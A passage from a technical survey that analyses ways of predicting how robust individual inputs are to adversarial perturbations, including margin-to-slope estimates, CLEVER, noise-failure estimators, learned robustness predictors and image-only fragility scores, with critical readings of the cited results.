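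Liu and colleagues found that attack strength has a similar effect on the distances themselves. On their small MNIST network, the average robust distance was 0.009 around adversarial examples from a one-step attack of size 0.1, 0.007 at size 0.05, and 0.002 around those from an attack designed to find the smallest change. An attacker who accepts a larger change can therefore produce a mislabelled input that is fairly stable. A large logit margin on such an input may correctly indicate stability, but it is not evidence that the label is correct.

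## Combining the logit margin with the local slope

Dividing the logit margin by its slope, the rate at which it can shrink near the seed, gives an estimate of the input margin.

### The first-order distance

Let c be the class that the network gives the seed x, let j be a rival class, and let g_j = f_c − f_j be the difference between their logits. The label changes where some g_j falls to zero. Close to the seed, a small change δ has a roughly linear effect:

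g_j(x + δ) ≈ g_j(x) + ∇g_j(x) · δ.

Now find the largest fall that a change of limited size can cause. If no pixel value may change by more than r, the most harmful change moves every value by r in the direction that lowers g_j. The total fall is then r times the sum of the absolute gradient components. For changes of size r in the Lp norm, the largest fall is r‖∇g_j(x)‖_q, where the Lq norm is the dual norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Setting the fall equal to g_j(x) and taking the nearest rival gives the first-order distance, which the FAB attack also computes in its first step:

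d₁(x) = min g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖_q, with the minimum running over the rival classes j.

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the same duality produces both the one-step attack and the distance to a linear boundary. For a linear classifier, d₁ is exact. Computing it on CIFAR-10 takes one run of the classifier and nine backward passes, all at the seed, so it predicts fragility without testing any other inputs.

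The invented seeds below show why neither part is enough alone. The slope is the dual norm of the gradient.

| Seed | Logit margin | Slope | First-order distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The logit margin alone ranks A as more robust than B, although A's boundary is closer. The slope alone ranks D above C, although D's boundary is five times closer. The ratio of margin to slope ranks both pairs correctly, and multiplying every logit by the same number doesn't change it.

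The norm used to measure the slope has to match the limit on the perturbation. Suppose one seed's gradient has 3,072 components of 0.01, and another's has 100 components of 0.1 and zeros elsewhere. Huang and colleagues' gradient score uses the largest component, which makes the second seed look ten times as steep. But the components sum to 30.7 at the first seed and 10 at the second, so if every pixel can change by up to the same amount, the logit margin can shrink about three times as fast at the first seed. The largest component is the correct slope only when the limit is on the total change across all pixels.

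*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a training method that uses the first-order distance in its loss to push every image's estimated margin above a minimum. On a network trained this way, a high estimate is weaker evidence that the boundary is far away, because training could raise the estimate by reducing the slope at the seed without moving the boundary.

### Where the linear approximation fails

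Curvature can make the estimated distance too large or too small. A seed with a logit margin of 1 and a slope of 1 has an estimated distance of 1. If the margin at distance t is really 1 − t − 10t², it reaches zero at about 0.27. If it is 1 − t + 0.3t², it never reaches zero in that direction.

In a ReLU network, the logits are linear within each of many small pieces of the input space, and the slope jumps from one piece to the next instead of changing smoothly. Suppose the lead is 1 and the slope is 1 for the first 0.01 and 50 after that. The lead then vanishes at about 0.0298, so the seed has an adversarial example within a radius of 0.03, but the estimated distance is still 1. No calculation confined to the seed can detect this, because the network is exactly linear near the seed.

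The estimate is also meaningless where the gradient is zero. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* excludes such images. For the rest, it separately measures how far a one-step attack falls short of the linear prediction and how much drift appears as an attack takes more steps. Both measurements require running an attack, so they can show where the approximation failed on a sample of seeds but can't predict whether it will fail on a new one.

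Replacing the slope at the seed with the steepest slope in the region turns the estimate into a guarantee. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) proves this local version of the Lipschitz guarantee for Euclidean distance. The label stays the same at any distance below both r and the logit margin divided by L, where L is the steepest slope of any g_j within radius r. In the example with the kink, L is 50, which guarantees the label up to a distance of 0.02.

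L is hard to find. Sampling finds steep points but can miss the steepest one. Khazem gives a similar caveat about a training method that keeps predictions stable under sampled changes, since a small average change in predictions doesn't imply a small worst-case change.

### CLEVER

CLEVER tries to estimate the steepest slope from the ones it samples. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compute it as follows for each rival class:

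1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the seed and keep the largest gradient size among them.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper limit as L.
4. Divide the logit difference at the seed by L, and cap the result at the radius of the ball.

The score is the smallest result over the rival classes. The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maxima of large samples settle into a stable distribution, it belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit. The fitted limit can be higher than any slope in the sample.

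A statistical test did not reject the fit for 93% to 100% of images, depending on the network and norm. This supports the shape of the distribution for the sampled slopes. But if the steepest region fills a billionth of the ball, 512,000 sampled points will all miss it 99.95% of the time, and the maxima will not reflect it.

The ball was also very large, with a radius of 5. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all points drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball lie close to its surface. The average attack on one of the CIFAR-10 networks needed a Euclidean change of only 0.195, so the score depended mostly on slopes measured about 25 times as far from the input as the boundary.

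The table compares average Euclidean distances for 100 test images on four CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Distance found by an attack | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| Seven-layer convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| Same, with defensive distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| Same, with bounded activations | 0.159 | 0.045 |

The score and the attack give the same order for five of the six pairs of networks, but the attack distance is 1.2 times the score on one network and 3.5 times the score on another. These averages can't show whether the ratio varies as much between images on a single network. If it does, the score will often rank seeds wrongly.

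For some images, the score exceeded a known upper bound, the problem that Webb and colleagues raised. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, the Euclidean score was greater than the distance to an actual adversarial example for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. The proportion was at most 4% on the two other ImageNet networks. For L∞ changes, it was zero on all three.

Goodfellow (2018) objects in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing it, and that masked gradients make the estimate too high. For example, rounding the pixel values before classification makes the network's output a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

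Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the tester knows about the rounding and can ignore it when computing gradients. They tried this on 100 ImageNet images. With the second most likely class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the unprotected network and 0.102 with rounding, so the rounding no longer inflated the score. This answers the objection for masking that the tester can identify and bypass. It doesn't help with unnoticed masking, and it doesn't turn the estimate into a bound.

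The same paper adds a second-order version. It uses the slope b at the seed and the largest curvature a in the region, where curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. For a logit difference g, the estimated safe distance is

(−b + √(b² + 2ag)) / a.

As the largest curvature a approaches zero, this distance approaches the first-order distance g/b. If seed A, which has a margin of 2 and a slope of 10, had a largest curvature of 100, the distance would fall from 0.2 to 0.124. The formula requires smooth activations, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks, and estimating a still involves sampling the region.

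Weng and colleagues compared both versions on a CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations. Since both estimate a lower bound, the higher score is more informative as long as it stays below the true distance. When the target was the second most likely class, which is usually the easiest to reach, the second-order score was higher for 82% of images, though the averages were close, at 0.026 and 0.024. With a random target, it was higher for only 24%. All the averages stayed below the attack distances. The comparison doesn't show whether either version ranks images correctly.

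### Estimating the failure share

The same ratio can predict the failure share. For two classes and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, Han and colleagues estimate the probability that the label survives as

R ≈ Φ( g(x) / (σ‖∇g(x)‖₂) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The expression in brackets is the first-order Euclidean distance divided by σ. With σ = 0.1, a distance of 0.2 gives a failure share of 2.3%, and a distance of 0.5 gives about 3 in 10 million.

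On CIFAR-10 this noise has a length of about 5.5, far more than either distance. But it points in a random direction, and only its component along the gradient, typically about 0.1, moves the image towards the boundary.

With more than two classes, adding up the failure probabilities for each rival class would double-count noise that crosses more than one boundary. If two boundaries both lie at a distance of 0.2, 4.5% of noisy inputs fail when the boundaries are at right angles and 2.3% fail when they coincide. Han and colleagues account for the angles with a multivariate normal distribution.

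They also show that when there are many pixels, the formula works for other kinds of noise that affect each pixel independently. If the change to each value is drawn uniformly from −r to r, σ is r/√3. In an L∞ region, the failure share therefore depends on the Euclidean size of the gradient, while the input margin depends on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

The two measures can then rank seeds differently. If the seeds with 3,072 and 100 nonzero gradient components each have a logit margin of 0.04, and r is 0.03, the first seed has the closer boundary, at about 0.0013 compared with 0.004. But its failure share is only about 0.0015%, compared with about 1% for the second seed. Ranking the two seeds by their largest gradient component happens to give the correct order of failure shares. Something similar may help explain why Huang and colleagues' gradient score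 correlated fairly well with the failure share despite using the wrong norm for the input margin.

Han and colleagues call this the Taylor estimator. For boundaries with a simple kind of curvature, they prove a bound on its error that grows with the noise and with the curvature relative to the slope. A second estimator averages the logit differences over several noisy copies of the seed before applying the formula. Averaging accounts for curvature that is the same in every direction, so only uneven curvature adds to this estimator's error bound.

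In experiments, the averaged estimator came closest to the share measured with 10,000 random points, followed by the Taylor estimator. The classifier's confidence was the least accurate. Confidence doesn't depend on the amount of noise, and it matches a simplified form of the Taylor estimator only when all the gradients are equal in size. Both estimators stayed accurate at higher noise levels on networks trained to have small gradients. These networks tend to be more nearly linear around each image.

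On a graphics processor, 50 CIFAR-10 images took 2 seconds with the Taylor estimator, 6 seconds with the averaged one and almost 20 minutes with random points. These times imply that the two estimators are about 600 and 200 times faster than random points, but the paper's text gives speed-ups of 35 and 17. The averaged estimator used five noisy copies per image in the timing test and 500 in the accuracy comparison.

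The accuracy results are weak evidence about rare failures. With 10,000 points, the benchmark can't measure failure shares far below 1 in 10,000, but the random CIFAR-10 regions in Huang and colleagues' experiments had a typical share of about one in a million, if their logarithms are natural. At that level, small errors in the distance have large effects, and estimating a boundary at 4.5σ instead of 5σ raises the predicted share twelvefold. Also, when σ is small and almost every label survives, an estimator that always returned 1 would have a low average error but couldn't rank seeds.

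The table shows the computation each estimate takes for one CIFAR-10 image. The CLEVER rows use the settings from the original experiments, with new points sampled for each of the nine rival classes.

| Estimate | Predicts | Points used besides the seed | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order distance | Input margin | 0 | 9 |
| CLEVER | Lower bound on the input margin | 4.6 million | 4.6 million |
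| Second-order CLEVER | Lower bound on the input margin | 180,000 | 9, plus curvature calculations at every point |
| Taylor estimator | Failure share | 0 | 9 |
| Averaged estimator | Failure share | 5 | 45 |

All five are predictions because none checks the label at any point other than the seed. The averaged estimator only just qualifies, because it already computes the logits at five other points and could check the labels there with no extra work. CLEVER takes far more computation than testing the image directly. A 100-step attack takes 100 gradients, so a tester could run about 46,000 attacks with the same computation. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough, instead of the 500 counted here, but even 50 batches would take as much computation as 4,600 attacks.

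### A theorem on misleading confidence

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (October 2026) states a theorem that the logit margin and the loss at a point do not limit how steep the classifier is around it. For any numbers τ, ε and C, some classifier has a logit margin above τ and a loss below ε at a point, yet a local Lipschitz constant above C in a region around that point.

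The proof constructs a classifier with two logits. Let u be a direction of length 1, and let

f₁(z) = A − n(z − x₀) · u and f₂(z) = 0.

At x₀ the logit margin is A and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᴬ), which approaches 0 as A grows. Moving a distance t along u changes the first logit by nt, so the Lipschitz constant is at least n. Since A and n can be chosen independently, both can be arbitrarily large.

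A steep classifier can be robust if its margin is large enough, and the theorem doesn't establish that the label changes anywhere in the region. The constructed classifier is linear, so its boundary lies at a Euclidean distance of exactly A/n. With A = 1,000 and n = 101, the Lipschitz constant exceeds 100, but the nearest adversarial example is almost 10 away. The same construction yields a fragile point if n is larger than A/r, which puts the boundary within radius r. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the distance is 0.01.

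The paper presents the theorem as a limitation of signals computed only at the original image, including gradients. But the logit gradient at x₀ has size n, so the first-order distance is exact for this classifier. The loss gradient would hide the problem, because the classifier's confidence shrinks it to about 0.045 when A is 10 and n is 1,000. The logit gradient would also fail only if the classifier's slope changed away from the seed, as in the example with the kink.

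An existence proof like this shows that a large margin and a small loss do not guarantee that a point is stable for every classifier. It does not show how often training produces unstable points with these properties, because the classifier in the proof is chosen by hand. Most adversarially trained networks have strong margin consistency, which suggests that misleading margins are fairly uncommon in them, but the two exceptions show that trained networks can have many.

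The paper's experiments address the question only indirectly. They select training images by how much the logits change between an image and an altered copy, divided by the distance between the two images. On CIFAR-10, attacking only the top 20% of each training batch by this measure gave 38.5% robust accuracy under a 50-step attack. Selecting by logit margin gave 31.9%, no better than random selection at 32.0%.

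This suggests that information from a second point helps choose training images, but a better training result doesn't show that the score identifies fragile regions. The alterations include flips and shifts, which usually move an image far outside a region of radius 0.03.

### Predicting attack effort on person detectors

In September 2026, Xu and colleagues tested whether a score based on slope and curvature predicts how much work an attack will need. For their object detectors, failure meant a missed person in a street scene and not a changed label. Their margin g is the logarithm of the detector's confidence in a person minus the logarithm of the detection threshold. With slope b and curvature κ along the steepest downward direction, both measured at the original image, the score is

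2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg)).

When κ is zero, the score equals the first-order distance g/b. For the earlier lead of 1 − t − 10t², κ is −20 and the score is 0.27, the correct distance. For 1 − t + 0.3t², the square root has no real value because the lead never reaches zero. An image that shows several people gets the lowest of their scores. The calculation takes one gradient and one curvature product per person and uses no other point in the region, so the score is a prediction.

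Xu and colleagues compared it with the number of steps before an attack first succeeded.

| Image collection | Spearman correlation, first attack | Spearman correlation, second attack |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 0.975 | 0.607 |
| EventPed | 0.922 | 0.701 |

A later table in the paper gives slightly different values for EventPed, 0.929 and 0.735. Of the 20% of images that the score rated hardest, 85% on BDD100K and 73% on EventPed were also among the hardest 20% for the first attack, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

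The correlations near 1 are partly due to how the attacks work. Both attacks follow gradients in small steps of fixed size, so the number of steps roughly measures distance along a path that starts in the direction the score uses. The second attack's lower correlations show how much the result depends on the measurement method. As with FAB, agreement with a tool that uses no gradients would be stronger evidence.

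The study also used only one detector design and didn't compare the score with g/b or with confidence alone, so it doesn't show whether curvature contributed anything. In a ReLU classifier, curvature would contribute nothing, because the logits have zero curvature almost everywhere and the score would reduce to the first-order distance.

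## Predictors trained on measured robustness, and signals read from the image

Formulas such as the logit margin and the first-order distance each leave something out, such as the slope or the curvature. A tester can avoid choosing a formula by measuring the robustness of some inputs and training a second model to predict it for others. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Attack a few thousand inputs and record the distance to the nearest failure found around each one.
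2. Run the target network on the same inputs and record the features from its last hidden layer.
3. Train a small network to predict the recorded distance from the features.
4. For a new input, run the target once and pass its features to the small network.

The last step tests no other point in the region, so the result is a prediction. The measurements in the first step take a lot of computation, but the tester makes them only once per target. The features determine the logits, so a predictor that uses the features has all the information in the logit margin and possibly more.

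### A network that reads the target's neurons

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Predicted Robustness as QoS for Deep Neural Network Models*, trained robustness predictors for eight networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and for one on ImageNet. They measured robustness with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that alters the label. For each of the eight smaller networks, they trained the predictor on 10,000 measurements on training images and tested it on 1,000 test images. The predictor for a VGG network on CIFAR-10 passes 512 features through layers of 256, 256 and 10 neurons, and outputs a single distance.

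They compared it with three simpler signals, and fitted a polynomial to turn each one into a distance. One is the target's confidence, and the other two measure how unusual an input's features are compared with those of the training images. Likelihood-based surprise is the negative logarithm of the density of training features around the input. Distance-based surprise is the distance from the input to the nearest training image with the same label, divided by the distance from that image to the nearest one with a different label.

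The table gives Pearson correlations with the distance found by the attack. The last column divides the predictor's average error by the average distance.

| Target | Predictor | Confidence | Distance-based surprise | Predictor's relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 12% |
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 9% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 9% |
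| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 22% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 28% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 30% |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 31% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.61 | not tested | 34% |

Likelihood-based surprise did worse than the predictor on all eight smaller targets, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.63.

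The paper's claim of 10% to 34% additional error compared with the full analysis comes from the last column. These figures are averages, so the error on a single image can be much larger. They also need a baseline, because on LeNet-5 both surprise scores had a relative error of only 34% even though they were almost unrelated to the distance. The predictor's 9% is a large improvement. On ImageNet, the predictor's 34% is only slightly better than the 37% for confidence, even though the predictor was trained on 100,000 measurements.

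Confidence was also a weak baseline because it rounds to 1 on most images. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the polynomial based on confidence had an average error of 140.52 when the average distance was 0.18. An error that large is a failure of the polynomial and is little evidence of how well confidence ranks images. The logit margin doesn't saturate like this, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it. For ImageNet, they copied the weights of the target's final layer into the predictor's first layer, so the predictor began training with something close to the logits. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the predictors learned beyond the logit margin.

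On VGG-19, the predictor's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the Carlini–Wagner distances, compared with 0.73 and 0.76 for the distances found by two other attacks. The other attacks may be noisier. The predictor may also have learned where the Carlini–Wagner attack tends to overestimate the distance, which would raise the correlation without making the predictions more accurate. Testing the predictor against a different attack would help distinguish these explanations.

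For 5,000 inputs, the predictor took less than 0.2 seconds, while the attack took between 33 minutes and 12 hours, depending on the target. At the slowest rate, the 10,000 measurements used for training would take about a day. The predictors also worked for poorly trained targets. On five LeNet-5 networks with accuracies from 76% to 95%, the correlation was at least 0.9.

### The pseudo-margin

Ngnawé and colleagues make the missing comparison with the logit margin, but only for the two adversarially trained networks where the logit margin was a poor indicator. They sampled 5,000 training images, set 1,000 of them aside for validation, and measured the input margins. They then trained a network with five layers of 512 neurons to predict the margin from the target's features, and called its output a pseudo-margin.

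| Network and signal | Kendall | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exception, logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| First exception, pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| Second exception, logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Second exception, pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

Compared with the logits, pseudo-margins raised the proportion of correctly ordered image pairs from 64% to about 79% on one network and from about 72% to 81% on the other. Both Kendall values are still below 0.68, the lowest value for the plain logit margin on the 30 regular CIFAR networks. Ngnawé and colleagues trained pseudo-margins only for the two exceptions, so it is unknown whether pseudo-margins would improve on the logit margin on networks where it already works well.

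The training objective may have limited the result. Ngnawé and colleagues minimised the squared error of each predicted margin, although they wanted a good ranking. If two images have margins of 0.02 and 0.04, overestimating the first by 0.015 and underestimating the second by the same amount reverses their order and puts both predictions on the wrong side of a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031). An error of the same size on an image with a margin of 0.2 adds just as much to the training loss but leaves the prediction on the correct side of that radius. A loss based on the order of pairs would put more weight on errors that matter to a tester.

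A predictor trained on measured robustness also learns the errors in those measurements. If masked gradients make an attack fail on some images, the predictor learns to predict large distances for such images, and testing it with the same attack on new images will not reveal the error. Ngnawé and colleagues note that training may be impossible if the target classifier resists attack on too many samples. They consider this unlikely because stronger attacks have so far broken every defence.

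### Detectors for rotation, rain and fog

The same method works for changes that norm balls don't describe. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* measures neighbour accuracy, the proportion of altered copies of an image that the target classifier labels correctly. Each copy is randomly rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to three pixels in each direction. An image counts as weak if its neighbour accuracy is below 75% or, in a second set of experiments, below 50%.

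The study proposes two detectors. DeepRobust-W is a small network that reads the target's features and decides whether an image is weak. Its training labels come from 50 altered copies of each training image, but a new image needs no queries beyond the ordinary run of the target. DeepRobust-B needs no access to the target's internals, but it sends the target 15 altered copies of each new image. If p_i is the proportion of copies that get label i, it computes

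λ = Σ p_i²

and flags the image if λ is low. For example, λ is 1 if all 15 copies get the same label, and 0.68 if 12 are labelled "bird" and three are labelled "cat".

DeepRobust-B doesn't need the true label, but it uses the labels the target assigns at other points, so it counts as a small test by the criterion used for norm balls. It also fails when the target gives all 15 copies the same wrong label, because λ is then 1 and the image looks robust.

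The study reports F1 scores, which combine precision, P, the proportion of flagged images that are weak, with recall, R, the proportion of weak images that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a proportion b of images are weak, flagging every image gives P = b and R = 1, so F1 is 2b/(1 + b). Any useful detector has to beat this value. The table gives averages over nine combinations of network and dataset. The last row is calculated from the study's counts.

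| Method | Extra queries per image | F1 at the 75% cut-off | F1 at the 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRobust-W | 0 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| DeepRobust-B | 15 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Low confidence | 0 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Flag every image | 0 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

DeepRobust-W is clearly useful, but the comparison with confidence is unfair. The confidence rule did worse than flagging everything because its threshold was far too strict. On one Fashion-MNIST network, it flagged only 439 images, of which 428 were weak, and missed thousands of other weak images. A looser threshold would have given it at least the score in the last row. Its high precision there suggests that confidence could have been competitive with DeepRobust-W.

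The near-perfect score for DeepRobust-B is also hard to explain, because 15 copies give only a rough estimate of neighbour accuracy. If an image's true neighbour accuracy is 80%, at least four of the 15 copies will fail about 35% of the time, which makes the image look weak at the 75% cut-off. Such errors should be common near the cut-off, yet F1 reached 0.99 on one network. This may be because the same copies supplied both λ and the neighbour accuracy used to check it. If so, the score would overstate how well 15 queries predict the target's behaviour on new alterations.

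The study also applied DeepRobust-W to three networks that steer a simulated car, with rain and fog added to the images. The average F1 was 0.58 at the 75% cut-off, compared with about 0.47 for flagging every image. DeepRobust-B can't be used here because steering angles are continuous and two copies almost never get exactly the same output.

### Detectors for an unseen network

All these predictors need measurements on the target itself. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) tried to avoid this by training detectors on three CIFAR networks (a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet) and using the detectors to predict which images would be easy to attack on a fourth, a wide ResNet.

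For each of the three networks, Raina and Gales found the smallest one-step attack that changed each image's label. They called an image attackable if this size was below 0.05 and robust if it was above 0.39. Each detector is a network with one hidden layer that takes as input the features from the network it was trained on and outputs the probability that the image is attackable. A second set of detectors does the same for robust images. For the unseen network, they averaged the three probabilities and raised the average to a power, because an image is less likely to be attackable on every network as the number of networks grows. The power doesn't change the order of the images, so it doesn't affect the results below, which use the best threshold for each method.

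The table gives F1 scores. The substitutes are the three networks used for training.

| Images to find | Dataset | Target's confidence | Substitutes' confidence | Trained detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Attackable on the target | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| Attackable on all four networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
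| Attackable on all four networks | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Robust on the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
| Robust on the target | CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
| Robust on all four networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Robust on all four networks | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

The detectors have a large advantage in finding images that are robust on all four networks. For attackable images, which matter most to someone looking for failures, the differences are small. On CIFAR-10, the target's own confidence was slightly better than the detectors at finding images attackable on the target, and running the target already produces it. As in the other studies, the baselines did not include the logit margin.

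A one-step attack is a crude measure of distance. Raina and Gales repeated the test with an eight-step attack that was not used to train the detectors, and had to lower the two thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10. The detectors were still the best at identifying attackable images, with an F1 score of 0.797 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.694 for the target's confidence. This is plausible because the two attacks ranked images similarly, with Spearman correlations of 0.84 or more.

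The choice of attack matters much more for text. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) trained detectors of attackable texts on three language models that classify film reviews and tweets, then tested them on a fourth model, Electra. The attack, TextFooler, replaces words with near-synonyms, and the size of a change is the distance between numerical representations of the original and altered texts. On film reviews, the detectors identified the texts attackable on Electra with an F1 score of 0.461, compared with 0.244 using Electra's confidence.

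The advantage disappeared when Raina and Gales measured attackability with BAE, an attack that gets its replacement words from a language model. For film reviews attackable on all four models, the detectors and both confidence baselines all scored 0.555, which would happen if no method could do better than flagging every text. The rankings of texts under the two attacks were only weakly correlated, below 0.2 on every model. Single attacks fooled the models on 61% to 85% of the reviews they had classified correctly, while at least one of four attacks succeeded on 96% to 98%.

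Raina and Gales attribute this to differences in the attacks' rules for which words they may replace and with what. Different rules allow different altered texts, so each attack in effect searches a different region around the same text. A detector trained on one kind of region may not work on another, just as a predictor of L∞ margins may not predict stability under rotation.

### Signals from a substitute or from the image alone

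Some signals need neither access to the target classifier nor measured robustness. *OTI* (Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such signal, the proportion of near-zero values in the gradient of a substitute network's loss with respect to the image. Because loss gradients shrink when a network is confident, this proportion may reflect the scale of the substitute's logits as much as the image.

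*OTI*, published in January 2026, goes further and uses no classifier at all. It claims that images are easier to attack when the object they show is small or has little texture. Its score, Object Texture Intensity, combines the two properties:

OTI(x) = ‖object(x) ⊙ (f ∗ x)‖₁ / (C × H × W).

Here f ∗ x is the image after a Sobel filter, which responds to sharp changes in brightness, and object(x) is 1 on pixels that belong to the object and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and the formula adds the absolute values and divides by the number of colour values in the image. The score is the object's share of the picture multiplied by its average texture, so an object that covers 10% of the picture with an average texture of 0.2 scores 0.02. A low score suggests that the image is easy to attack. Finding the object usually takes another trained network, so the method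 is model-free only in that it needs no classifier.

The paper gives two explanations. The first is that small or faint objects are hard to classify, so their images should lie closer to a decision boundary. The second is that adversarial changes consist largely of fine detail, and strong texture in the object may help resist them. Both are plausible, but the experiments test only whether the score predicts attack success.

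The main experiment ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by score, attacked them on a substitute network, and then tested the altered images on eight other networks. The table gives the increase in attack success for the lowest-scoring 10% of images, compared with random selection.

| Type of attack | Increase in success, percentage points |
|---|---|
| One substitute, any wrong label | 13.39 |
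| One substitute, a chosen wrong label | 6.79 |
| Several substitutes, any wrong label | 13.55 |
| One substitute, adversarially trained targets | 12.24 |

These gains are useful for a score that doesn't use the target, and they hold for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The value of any gain in attack success depends on the success rate for random images. The full score did better than either of its two parts, the object's area and the image's overall texture, and area usually did better than texture.

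Part of the increase may come from images that the target already mislabelled before the attack, because the paper's formula for success counts every image mislabelled afterwards. If small, faint objects are harder to classify, as the paper argues, the low-scoring images include more of these earlier mistakes. If the attack succeeds on half of the correctly labelled images in every group, each extra 10 points of error before the attack in the selected group would add 5 points to the measured success. That error would have to be about 27 points higher in the selected group to explain all 13.39 points, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

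All the results come from single runs. This matters less for the main experiment than for the smaller ones, because the main experiment's lowest tenth contains 5,000 images and the sampling error for one target is at most about 0.7 points. Repeating it would mainly show the effect of randomness in the attacks. By contrast, a test on medical images used only 200 images, so its lowest tenth contained 20. That test also took object outlines from human annotations, which a tester would not normally have for new images.

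### How much fragility belongs to the image

A signal that ignores the target can work only if fragility belongs partly to the image. The following equation separates the possible contributions to the input margin of image i on network s:

d(i, s) = a_i + b_s + c(i, s).

The term a_i is the image's own contribution, b_s is a shift shared by every image on network s, and c(i, s) is specific to the pair of image and network. A signal read from the image alone can predict at most a_i.

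The image could still make a large contribution even though Le and Cao found that the certified proportion differed by 83 percentage points between the best and worst of ten retrained MNIST networks. That proportion is an average over images. A change in b_s moves every image towards or away from the boundary without changing their order, so the average can vary greatly while the ranking stays the same.

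A calculation shows that their MNIST figures are compatible with a fixed ranking. It assumes that c is zero everywhere, that the image distances are normally distributed with a mean of 0.0071 and a standard deviation of 0.00085, and that the network shifts have the same standard deviation.

| Radius | Average certified, measured | Average certified, calculated | Standard deviation, measured | Standard deviation, calculated |
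|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 82% | 22.3 points | 21 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 53% | 28.9 points | 29 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 23% | 20.5 points | 23 points |

In this calculation, a typical shift is only about 12% of the average distance. It still greatly changes the certified proportion because the distances cluster around 0.007, so a small shift moves many images across the radius.

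The agreement doesn't prove that the ranking is fixed, because Le and Cao report only totals for each network. The certified proportions would look almost the same if each network assigned the distances to the images in a new random order. Their verifier also stopped after five minutes per image, so a network may have a low total partly because it is hard to verify.

Le and Cao's results on photographs of Mars weakly suggest that different networks were fragile on different images. At five of the six radii, the standard deviation between networks was about 5 or 6 points. If each network certified each image independently with the same probability, 100 images would produce 4 or 5 points by chance. A shift shared by all images would also have produced a higher correlation between the two halves of the test set than 0.31, the lowest value they found.

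Studies that follow individual images, such as Bosman and colleagues' comparison of margins across MNIST networks, provide more direct evidence. Most find that the image contributes substantially to robustness. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* found that neighbour accuracy under rotations and shifts differed by less than 20 percentage points between networks for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, 76% of Fashion-MNIST images and 81% of SVHN images. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, because many images have high neighbour accuracy on every network.

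The scores in Raina and Gales' image study also limit how many images can be attackable on the target but on none of the other three networks. The best F1 score on CIFAR-10 is 0.006, and it must be at least as high as the score from flagging every image, so at most 0.3% of the test images are in this group. If half of the images were attackable on each network independently, the figure would be about 6%.

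Robust images overlap much less across networks than fragile ones do. On CIFAR-10, every method scored almost the same on images that were robust on the target network as on the subset that were not robust on at least one other network. This suggests that few images were robust on all four. An image-only signal may therefore be better at finding images that are fragile on every network than images that are robust on a particular one.

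The correlation between networks also limits these signals. Suppose margins on any two networks, measured without error, have a correlation of 0.64, and the contributions in the equation are independent. Averaging exact margins from three substitutes instead of using one would raise the correlation with the target's margins from 0.64 to about 0.73, because the substitutes' individual peculiarities partly cancel. Even a perfect measure of the image's own contribution could not exceed a correlation of 0.8, the square root of 0.64, though this limit does not apply to signals read from the target itself.

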